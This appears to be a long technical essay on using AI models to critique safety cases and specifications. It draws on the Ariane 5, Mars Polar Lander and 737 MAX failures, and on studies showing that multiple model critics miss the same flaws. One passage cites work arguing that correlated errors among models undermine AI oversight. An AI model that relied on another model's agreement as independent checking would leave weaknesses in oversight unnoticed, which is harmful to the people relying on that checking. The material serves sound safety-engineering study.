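The models reviewed each argument against four criteria from the GSN standard, in order of difficulty: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether it breaks the rules of the notation, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether the premises justify the conclusion and what would defeat them. With three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, this produced 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews.

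One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95, when given a worked example and step-by-step instructions. With a plain request, the four models averaged between 2.92 and 3.59. The usefulness scores are more revealing than these averages, and the table gives each model's usefulness score with its best prompt.

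| Model | Released | Usefulness on notation | Usefulness on criticism of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | Spring 2025 | 1.85 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.15 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 3.20 | 3.55 |

All four were more useful on notation than on the argument itself, which is the wrong way round for anyone worried about another Nimrod.

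The hospital pump's case claimed, without support, that "overinfusion" (too much of the drug) "is mitigated". DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and called for test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini flagged it too, but wrongly reported that a second claim with the same label also lacked support. All four models missed some unfinished claims, which are the closest thing in these cases to a hazard left open, and sometimes they found none.

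The models also criticised documents cited in the assurance cases that they had not been given. Their scores for the cases agreed with each other less often than chance would predict in nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt, so a single model's overall mark is weak evidence of a case's quality.

The experiment can't show what share of real flaws the models caught, because no list of the flaws existed. A review could score well by being clear and specific about minor problems while missing a fatal one.

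### Defeaters that experts could not agree on

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 proposed defeaters for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool and added about 32% of its defeaters to their own assurance cases. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters in that study, and the model alone about 30%.

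Viger argues that the false defeaters a model invents do little harm, because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. That is an advantage over having a model write the argument. But if engineers reject about two of every three suggestions, they may start rejecting them out of habit. A long list of answered defeaters can also look like thorough scrutiny even if the important one is missing.

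A paper posted in July 2026 returned to GPT-4's defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured how far two human reviewers had agreed about their quality. The reviewers had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as 0 (absent), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). The measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

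A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers gave the same score to the "why" of 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%. Since both gave mostly 2s, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier to do the rating and report an average score of 0.84 out of 1. Despite this high score, the classifier isn't far better than the humans. They tested it mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, and the score appears to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. If one reviewer says 1 and the other says 2, either answer would be correct. When rating the "why" of the 42 cruise control defeaters, the classifier answered 2 for 40 of them. When its answers were compared with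 one reviewer at a time, its scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.69.

The disagreement between the human reviewers is the more useful finding, because if two reviewers can't agree on whether a defeater gives a good reason, there is no obvious standard for judging a machine's defeaters.

### Whether newer models change the picture

The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and GPT-4 is from 2023. AI companies have released several generations since then, and current models are very likely much better critics, just as newer chatbots drafted better than the GPT-4o tool in the Idaho trial.

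Some of the weaknesses no longer matter much. Ordinary software can find every unfinished claim and duplicate label, so nobody needs a language model for that. A reviewer can give the model the supporting documents so it doesn't have to guess what they contain. But even a very capable model can't cite a complaint that nobody put in the files.

These experiments don't show whether a current model finds the most important flaw in a full safety case. A company could test this by planting flaws of the four kinds above in its own old safety cases and counting how many the model finds. It should also include sound arguments to measure how often the model wrongly flags them. The Nimrod safety case would be a poor test because the model's training data may include accounts of the accident that identify the flaws.

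### A review order

A reviewer who starts with the draft's argument will tend to follow it, for the same reason that analysts anchor on an AI's hazard list, so the reviewer should see the argument last. *LLMs as Judges* notes that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewing this way takes time, so the full procedure only makes sense for hazards that could kill someone.

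1. Start from the evidence. Give the reviewer the top claim, the design and the test reports, but not the argument. For each report, the reviewer writes down what it measured and the most that anyone could conclude from it. Forty tests at mealtime speed support a claim about mealtimes.
2. Build upwards. The reviewer asks what else would have to be true for these modest claims to add up to a safe pump, such as that the alarm works at a trickle and that a sleeping wearer hears it.
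3. List defeaters before reading the draft's own. The reviewer should ask people who use and repair the device. For the Nimrod, that meant ground crew, and for the pump it means parents and diabetes nurses. It also helps to write the best short argument that the pump is unsafe. An AI can make its own list from the same files, without seeing the reviewer's.
4. Open the draft and compare. The reviewer looks for claims that go further than the evidence did in step 1, reports that the draft never cites, and defeaters that it doesn't answer. Sometimes the draft will contain a good argument that the reviewer missed.
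5. Settle every difference. The author refutes the defeater, finds new evidence or changes the design, or else a named person accepts the remaining risk in writing. "Further work" leaves the hazard open, and "Tolerable" counts only if the reviewer can follow it down to evidence about the pump that the company is actually going to sell.

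## Checking the specification itself

A good argument with accurate evidence can show that a device meets its specification even if the specification is wrong. The insulin pump's 25-unit dose limit suits adults but could kill a small child. None of the checks described so far would catch this unless a reviewer asked who would wear the pump.

### What tests and proofs leave out

Showing that a device is safe takes two steps:

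1. design + assumptions ⇒ specification
2. specification + facts about the world ⇒ safety

Testing against a specification addresses only step 1, since testers take the expected results from the specification. A mathematical proof covers every dose instead of the few dozen that testers tried, but a proof that the pump never delivers more than 25 units at once is valid whether or not 25 units would be fatal.

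Formal methods help a little with step 2. Engineers who try to write a requirement in logic often discover that it is ambiguous or contradicts another one. A realistic test can also reveal situations that the specification didn't cover. Investigations of three famous failures show that people rarely find such problems by luck.

### Ariane 5 and the missing flight path

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, including nearly all the software, came from the older Ariane 4.

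Part of that software aligns the unit on the launch pad by working out which way is down and which is north. On Ariane 4 the alignment routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed the launch team to halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

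The rocket then failed as follows:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4.
2. The alignment routine calculated a number related to that speed, called the horizontal bias, and tried to convert it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one. A signed 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767, and the horizontal bias was too large.
3. The conversion caused an error. Under the specification, any such error had to shut down the unit's processor.
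4. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

Shutting down a unit is sensible if a chip has broken, because the backup probably still works. It doesn't help if both units share a design error. Similarly, a second copy of the same AI model may repeat the first one's mistake.

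The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They analysed every conversion, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project's partners jointly approved the decision and also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

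All the major partners and some outside experts took part in the Ariane 501 reviews. The specification contained no flight path, and the source code did not refer to the reason for leaving three variables unprotected. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption behind that decision from outside reviewers, "though not deliberately".

Testing had the same gap. The supplier did not simulate an Ariane 5 flight, mainly because the specification didn't include one. The project's engineers had planned to connect the real unit to their simulation of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to replace the unit with a software model, partly because they thought its own tests had fully qualified it.

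A reviewer could have exposed the flaw by asking how large the horizontal bias can get in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 5 flight, because anyone answering would have had to look up the trajectory. Asking why the routine was still running after lift-off would also have exposed it, without any arithmetic.

### Mars Polar Lander and the missing sentence

In late 1999 NASA lost two Mars spacecraft within three months. The congressional *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* states that the contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data for Mars Climate Orbiter in English units when the specification called for metric. This was a failure of verification, since anyone who compared the data with the specification could have found the error. Mars Polar Lander had a subtler problem, because a requirement had disappeared before the programmers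 saw it.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor signal touchdown for a few milliseconds. Engineers knew about these false signals, so they wrote system requirements that ruled out using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, which they later changed to 40 metres. When engineers turned the system requirements into software requirements, they left this restriction out.

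The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It couldn't cut the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, but it would then act on a touchdown recorded at 1,500 metres. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

Whether this happened depended on how long the false signal lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never produce two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. In between, if the signal lasts t milliseconds and starts at a random moment, the chance is

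(t − 10) / 10

so a 12-millisecond signal has a 20% chance of causing a crash. When engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in Martian cold, one leg gave a signal of at least 25 milliseconds each time. Either would have been enough.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain. The review board behind JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless had little doubt that this was the cause. (JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed the mission for NASA.)

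Lockheed Martin's reviewers went through the touchdown code on 30 June 1997, two weeks after a leg test had shown signs of the false signals. The software requirements they had lacked the crucial sentence. The engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there, and nobody there knew about the signals. The code also had a reassuring safeguard, which checked at 40 metres for any sensor still signalling touchdown and ignored it as faulty. Engineers tested this with a sensor stuck on, and it worked. But a sensor that had signalled briefly and then stopped would pass the check, and the software would still have a touchdown stored.

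After the orbiter's loss, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to search for ways the landing could fail. They listed the right hazard, a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's general description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. A more specific question would have been harder to answer with a general assurance: "A sensor signals touchdown for 25 milliseconds at 1,500 metres and then stops. What value is in memory at 40 metres?"

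An engineer testing the next lander found the fault by accident. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go when he noticed, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored touchdown signal. Tests based on the software requirements couldn't be expected to find the fault, because nobody had included protection against early touchdown signals in those requirements.

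### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor triggered MCAS on two flights soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

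Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing based the rating on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with normal use of the controls, immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the emergency procedure from memory. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

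The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification as Joint Authorities Technical Review. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the arithmetic behind Boeing's confidence. A pilot would take one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved only

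0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which a pilot should be able to overcome. The four seconds came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. JATR found no studies to support the figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even with events they expected.

On the two accident flights, the first automatic movement lasted nine or ten seconds, which at the same rate is about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot stopped correcting it, and on the first flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each of them.

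Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check the hazard rating, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement, without the sensor fault that might cause it. In the accidents, a false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude instruments disagreed. The simulator test therefore didn't show how pilots would respond when they had to diagnose several problems at once, as the accident crews did.

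Meanwhile, MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing first designed it for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall. The system safety assessment covered revision C of the requirements, which had only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. JATR saw no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. However, the NTSB reports that after Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator and Boeing kept the same rating.

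The reviewers included Boeing's engineers and test pilots, the FAA, and a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people to which the FAA had delegated much of the certification. The FAA office that oversaw this unit had 45 staff. Boeing kept its assumptions in "coordination sheets", separate from its requirements database, and gave the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment. It also scattered the description of MCAS across several documents. JATR concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or the limits of its authority over the stabilizer.

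Someone needed to ask what else the pilots would see, hear and feel when a sensor failed, and how long airline pilots take to work out the cause. Asking which revision the safety assessment covered would have been enough to catch the expansion of MCAS.

### Could an AI critic have found these flaws?

These answers are judgements, and hindsight biases them in the critic's favour. Anyone who knows how a rocket failed can pick out the one question that mattered, but a critic at the time would have raised it among hundreds of others. As with the Nimrod, testing current models on these cases wouldn't be conclusive, because accounts of them are almost certainly in the models' training data.

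| Flaw | Would a current AI model, given the reviewers' documents, have found it? |
|---|---|
| Ariane 5: horizontal bias too large | It would probably have asked for the trajectory, but could not have shown that the number was too large |
| Ariane 5: alignment after lift-off | Probably, if it had the countdown plans for both rockets |
| Mars Polar Lander: missing sentence | Very likely, if it had both sets of requirements |
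| Mars Polar Lander: stored touchdown | Probably, if it also had the code and the leg test results |
| 737 MAX: outdated safety assessment | Very likely with Boeing's internal files; doubtful with the FAA's |
| 737 MAX: pilots' reaction time | Uncertain, because the figure came from the regulator's own guidance |

The missing sentence is the most favourable case for AI checking, because comparing two lists of requirements is tedious for people and a model can do it every night. An engineer could still have dismissed the finding. The sentence didn't mention false signals, and the software might have seemed to comply because it couldn't cut the engines until 40 metres. To see the danger, someone had to combine the requirements, the code and the leg test, which different people knew about. AI could perhaps help most with this, as long as a company gives it all three.

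Engineers on Ariane 5 already knew about the unprotected conversion, so a critic that found it would have added nothing. The critic would have had to reject their claim of a large margin, but the partners had agreed to leave the data that refuted this claim out of the specification. At best, the critic could have asked for a number and refused to accept the margin without one. That could have helped only if the partners had treated the request as a blocking problem rather than as one more comment to close.

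The FAA's case is worse, because a critic that reads only what the applicant submits lacks the same information as the regulator. It might have noticed that the description of MCAS was incomplete, but it could not have known about simulator tests described only in Boeing's files. Finding a flaw also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" as well as faulty technical assumptions.

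### When AI writes the specification and the proof

In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Such proofs were once practical for only a few projects, but AI systems now produce them at scale, which makes them realistic for ordinary products. The remaining risk lies mostly in the statement the AI proved and the assumptions it used.

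Ariane 5 shows both the benefit and the limit of asking for a proof. Suppose the engineers had asked for a proof that no conversion could overflow. They could not have completed it until someone supplied a maximum for the horizontal bias. An engineer would probably have supplied Ariane 4's maximum, and the proof would then have succeeded. The proof alone would not have prevented the explosion, but the mistake would have been a single line in a list of assumptions, where a reviewer would have had a much better chance of noticing it.

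If AI also translates the requirement into logic, the formal statement itself may be wrong. Each statement in this table is supposed to mean that the pump sounds an alarm within two hours of a blockage.

| Fault | Formal statement, put into words | A bad pump that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Whenever an alarm sounds, the tube has been blocked for less than two hours | One that never sounds an alarm |
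| Vacuous | Whenever the tube is completely blocked and insulin is coming out of it, an alarm sounds within two hours | Any pump, since the two conditions can't both hold |
| Too weak | Whenever the tube is blocked, an alarm sounds at some point in the next two hours | One whose alarm sounds all day, so that the wearer learns to ignore it |

A proof checker would accept a correct proof of any of them.

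In Bloomfield's translation trial, Gemini Pro changed the meaning of about one in eight safety-case claims. At that rate, AI would change the meaning of about 25 of a pump's 200 requirements. The rate may be different for requirements, and newer models are probably more accurate. The count also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from those that make a requirement vacuous or too weak, which would let a bad pump pass.

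A company can use examples to measure whether a formal specification is too weak, too strict or vacuous. Without looking at the specification, engineers describe, say, 50 acceptable ways a pump could behave and 50 unacceptable ones. Software then checks which of these the specification permits. If it permits 10 of the unacceptable behaviors, it is too weak. If it forbids some of the acceptable ones, it is too strict or wrong. A vacuous specification permits all 100. The score is only as good as the examples, so if the engineers think only of adult patients, it won't show whether the specification is right for children.

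### Checking one requirement

The pump's requirement reads, "If the tube is completely blocked, the pump shall sound an alarm within two hours." The following checks use invented figures.

When the tube blocks, the pump keeps pushing insulin into it, and the pressure rises until a sensor triggers the alarm. If this takes 1.5 units of trapped insulin, the delay is 1.5 units divided by the delivery rate.

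| Situation | Rate (units per hour) | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow mealtime dose | 12 | 7.5 minutes |
| Adult overnight | 1 | 1.5 hours |
| Small child overnight | 0.1 | 15 hours |

The pump meets the two-hour limit only if the rate is at least 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 units per hour. Nobody wrote this condition down, because every adult in the original trial satisfied it. It belongs in an assumption register, a list of what must be true for the requirements to keep people safe. Each entry needs a named owner who has to defend it and who hears about any change that might make it false.

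| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Check again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wearer needs less than 0.75 units per hour | Clinical lead | Records of adult users | The company sells to a new group or permits lower rates |
| The sensor trips after no more than 1.5 units | Sensor engineer | Bench tests | The tube, sensor or supplier changes |
| Two hours without insulin is acceptable | Clinical lead | Clinical studies | The type of insulin or the users change |
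| A sleeping wearer or parent hears the alarm | Usability engineer | Home trial | The speaker, the case or the users change |

Writing the first entry exposes the problem, because a clinical lead who knows the company sells to children can't sign it. Boeing also recorded its assumptions, but JATR found no obvious way for engineers working on the requirements to see them or to learn that one was no longer valid. The register should therefore be in the same database as the requirements, with each assumption linked to every requirement that relies on it.

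A register can also grow too long to be useful. An AI asked for hidden assumptions will list hundreds, including some that no one would doubt. The team should keep only those that could plausibly be false and would hurt someone if they were. Keeping the rest would make the important ones hard to find, as happened in the Ariane 5 documentation.

Next, someone who has never seen the original requirement reads only the formal version and explains it in plain language. A colleague might write, "However slowly the pump is running, a complete blockage sets off an alarm within two hours. The alarm could last for one second." The author will probably object to both sentences. The first is false when the pump runs slowly enough, and the second is possible only because nobody specified how long the alarm should last. Another AI model can do a cheap first pass, but the model that wrote the formula is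 a poor choice because its explanation may include what it left out of the formula.

The team then works through concrete scenarios, and people decide what should happen in each before they look at the requirement. Good ones come from complaints, from the limits of the permitted settings, and from events in an awkward order:

- A four-year-old's tube blocks at 10 p.m. at 0.1 units per hour. The parents would expect to be woken by midnight. The alarm sounds at 1 p.m. the next day.
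- The tube is squashed but not closed, and half the insulin gets through. The requirement covers only complete blockages, so the team has to decide whether this needs a requirement of its own.
- The tube blocks, pressure builds, and the wearer pauses the pump for a shower. The software may or may not still have the pressure reading when the pump restarts. This resembles the problem on Mars Polar Lander, where the danger lay in what the software remembered.

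Deliberate alterations test whether the checks themselves work. The team changes the specification or the design in a copy and sees whether anything fails.

| Alteration | What should happen | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the alarm from the design | The proof fails | The formal requirement is vacuous or wrong |
| Make the alarm sound constantly | A proof or test fails | The specification needs a limit on false alarms |
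| Change "two hours" to "two minutes" | The overnight test fails | The test isn't measuring the delay |
| Delete the requirement | A reviewer or an automatic comparison reports it missing | A real deletion could go unnoticed |

Lockheed Martin did the last of these by accident when the sentence about altitude disappeared, and no test or review caught it. Alterations can't show whether two hours is the right limit, which is a medical question for the clinical lead.

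After these checks, the team might rewrite the requirement as follows: "At every rate the software permits, a complete blockage shall set off an alarm within two hours, and the alarm shall continue until someone acknowledges it." The current pump fails this requirement for children. To pass at 0.1 units per hour, the sensor would have to trip after 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units instead of 1.5, which would probably cause more false alarms. Or the company could block rates below 0.75 units per hour and stop selling the pump for small children. Someone has to choose between these options before the pump goes on sale.

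The company also has to repeat the review whenever the design or its use changes. Ariane 5 used nearly unchanged alignment software on a new rocket. Boeing changed the MCAS software itself, but decided that its safety assessment didn't need revising because it considered high speed the critical case. Someone other than the people who want a change should decide whether it requires a new review. Repeating the whole review for every small update would be too expensive, so the company can use the links in the register to find which assumptions an update affects. Some links may not have been recorded, so the company also needs an occasional full review.

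Suppose the company fits the more sensitive sensor, and a year later the sales team asks for a rate of 0.05 units per hour so that infants can use the pump. The register sends the request to the clinical lead and the sensor engineer. They can turn it down before anyone changes the software, because the delay would be 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 hours, twice the limit.

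## Using several AI models to criticise a draft

An AI critic will miss some of the flaws in a safety case or its specification, and the obvious remedy is to add more critics. A company can have three models read the insulin pump's safety case in an afternoon. If none of them objects, whether that should count as three approvals depends on how often the models miss the same flaws.

### Merging, debating and revising

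Take the claim that the blockage alarm sounds in time overnight, which rests only on tests at mealtime speed. Developers commonly arrange several models in one of these ways:

- Separate critics with merged findings: each model reads the draft in its own session and lists its objections. Someone removes the duplicates and gives the engineers a single list. The engineers hear about the mealtime tests if any one of the critics notices them.
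- Debate: one model defends the claim, another attacks it, and they reply to each other for a few turns. A judge, which can be a person or another model, then decides whether the claim stands.
- Critic and reviser in a loop: a critic lists objections, a reviser changes the draft to meet them, and the critic reads the new version. The loop ends when the critic has no more objections or after a fixed number of rounds.

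This kind of review can miss errors. The Idaho tool has a review agent, yet its draft gave a leak limit that appears in none of the sources. But a company that adds critics expects each to catch some of what the others miss, and software engineers tested a very similar expectation in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The idea dates from 1978. It was long too expensive for most uses, but cheap AI-written programs have revived interest in it, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Its appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million.

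Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million.

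Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, the published failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs that one from Virginia failed on, though independence predicts less than one shared failure between them.

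Some of the shared faults were mistakes in reasoning. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form. More than one student checked only whether the angle was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with others.

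The programmers were mostly students writing small programs for one problem, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One possible explanation they give for the result is that compilers and tests catch most random slips, so the remaining faults are mainly misconceptions that many people share. Several rounds of AI criticism could likewise remove most of the random slips from a safety case and leave mainly shared misconceptions.

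Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes with a majority vote, the combinations were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some combinations were worse than some single programs. A company can therefore expect a benefit from a second reviewer, but it can't calculate that benefit by multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates.

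### Why separate critics miss the same flaws

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that if some inputs are harder than others, programs can fail together even when their programmers never communicate. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program. The mathematics applies equally well to critics of a safety case.

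Let m be the chance that a randomly chosen critic misses a particular flaw. It is small for an obvious flaw and close to 1 for a subtle one. Let μ be the average of m over all the flaws in the draft. If two critics work separately, the chance that both miss a particular flaw is m × m, so over the whole draft

P(both miss) = average of m²

The variance of m measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty:

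Var(m) = average of (m − μ)² = average of m² − μ²

Rearranging this and substituting it into the line above gives

P(both miss) = μ² + Var(m)

Assuming independence gives only μ². Since a variance can't be negative, this estimate is too optimistic unless every flaw is equally hard to find. This is because a flaw that one critic has missed is probably a hard one, so the next critic is likely to miss it too.

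In a hypothetical draft with 100 flaws, a critic misses each of 90 ordinary flaws 5% of the time and each of 10 hard ones 90% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135, and its variance across flaws is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.05)² = 0.065. If two such critics err independently on each flaw, they would both miss an average of 0.135² + 0.065 = 0.083, or 8.3%, of the flaws.

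| Number of critics | Share missed if errors were independent | Share actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 7.3% |

The second critic is well worth adding because it removes about five flaws, nearly all of them ordinary. The third removes only one more, and it would take 22 critics to bring the expected number of remaining flaws below one. Even that figure assumes that each critic has an independent 10% chance of noticing a hard flaw. Repeated runs of one model may miss the same flaws every time, just as Ariane 5's backup unit failed in the same way as the identical primary unit.

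Hard flaws also distort the overlap estimate suggested earlier for two experts reading a licence application. Each critic here finds 86.5 flaws on average, of which the other also finds 81.3. The usual estimate of the total is therefore 86.5 × 86.5 / 81.3 = 92.0. Together the critics have found 91.7. By this estimate 0.3 of a flaw remains, but the true figure is 8.3. The critics agree closely because both lists consist almost entirely of ordinary flaws.

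### Critics that work differently

The result changes if the critics use different methods, so that a flaw that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. For methods A and B,

P(both miss) = μ_A × μ_B + Cov(m_A, m_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if each tends to catch the flaws the other misses, in which case the pair catches more flaws than it would if their misses were independent.

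Suppose the critic from the earlier example is A, and B is a critic that misses 30% of the ordinary flaws but only 20% of the hard ones. On its own, B misses 29% of all flaws, more than twice as many as A. Together, A and B miss 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 3.15% of the flaws, compared with 8.3% for two critics like A. A company that bought the two critics with the best overall scores would probably not choose B.

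Littlewood and colleagues found a real example in railway signalling, where trained students looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs, 27 of them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. Each program contained eight faults modelled on ones that researchers had found at signalling contractors. Readers missed 70% of the faults that involved the labelling of train routes, while testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

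| What the team does | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Tests twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Reads once and tests once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Reads once and tests once, if errors were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, one of each beat two of the better method. In program 2 it also beat independence. Sixteen faults are too few to give precise figures, and the students were not signalling engineers, but the faults were realistic and nobody chose them to favour the theory. (The experiment took place before Littlewood and colleagues had developed this model.)

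### How similar language models are

Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes, though companies often assume otherwise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and résumé ratings. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

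One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two. A company that uses both might think it has two critics when it effectively has one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also accounts for how confident the models are in each answer. It found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

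Work on newer models supports this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two models were both wrong 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. So when one model is wrong, a given second model is also wrong about 60% of the time.

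Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three judges it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure describes how much independent information the votes contain, and doesn't mean that 1.4 judges could replace the three.

Two weak models can be wrong together more often than two strong ones even when their errors are less correlated, so lower correlation alone is not a good reason for a company to prefer weaker models. The errors of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average correlation of only 0.20, but the models were right just 66% of the time on average. By a rough calculation from these averages, two of them would be wrong together on about 16% of the pairs, compared with about 5% for two of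 the three strong models.

The errors of strong and weak models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weak model can notice some of what the strong ones miss. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six strong ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a dataset about safe responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

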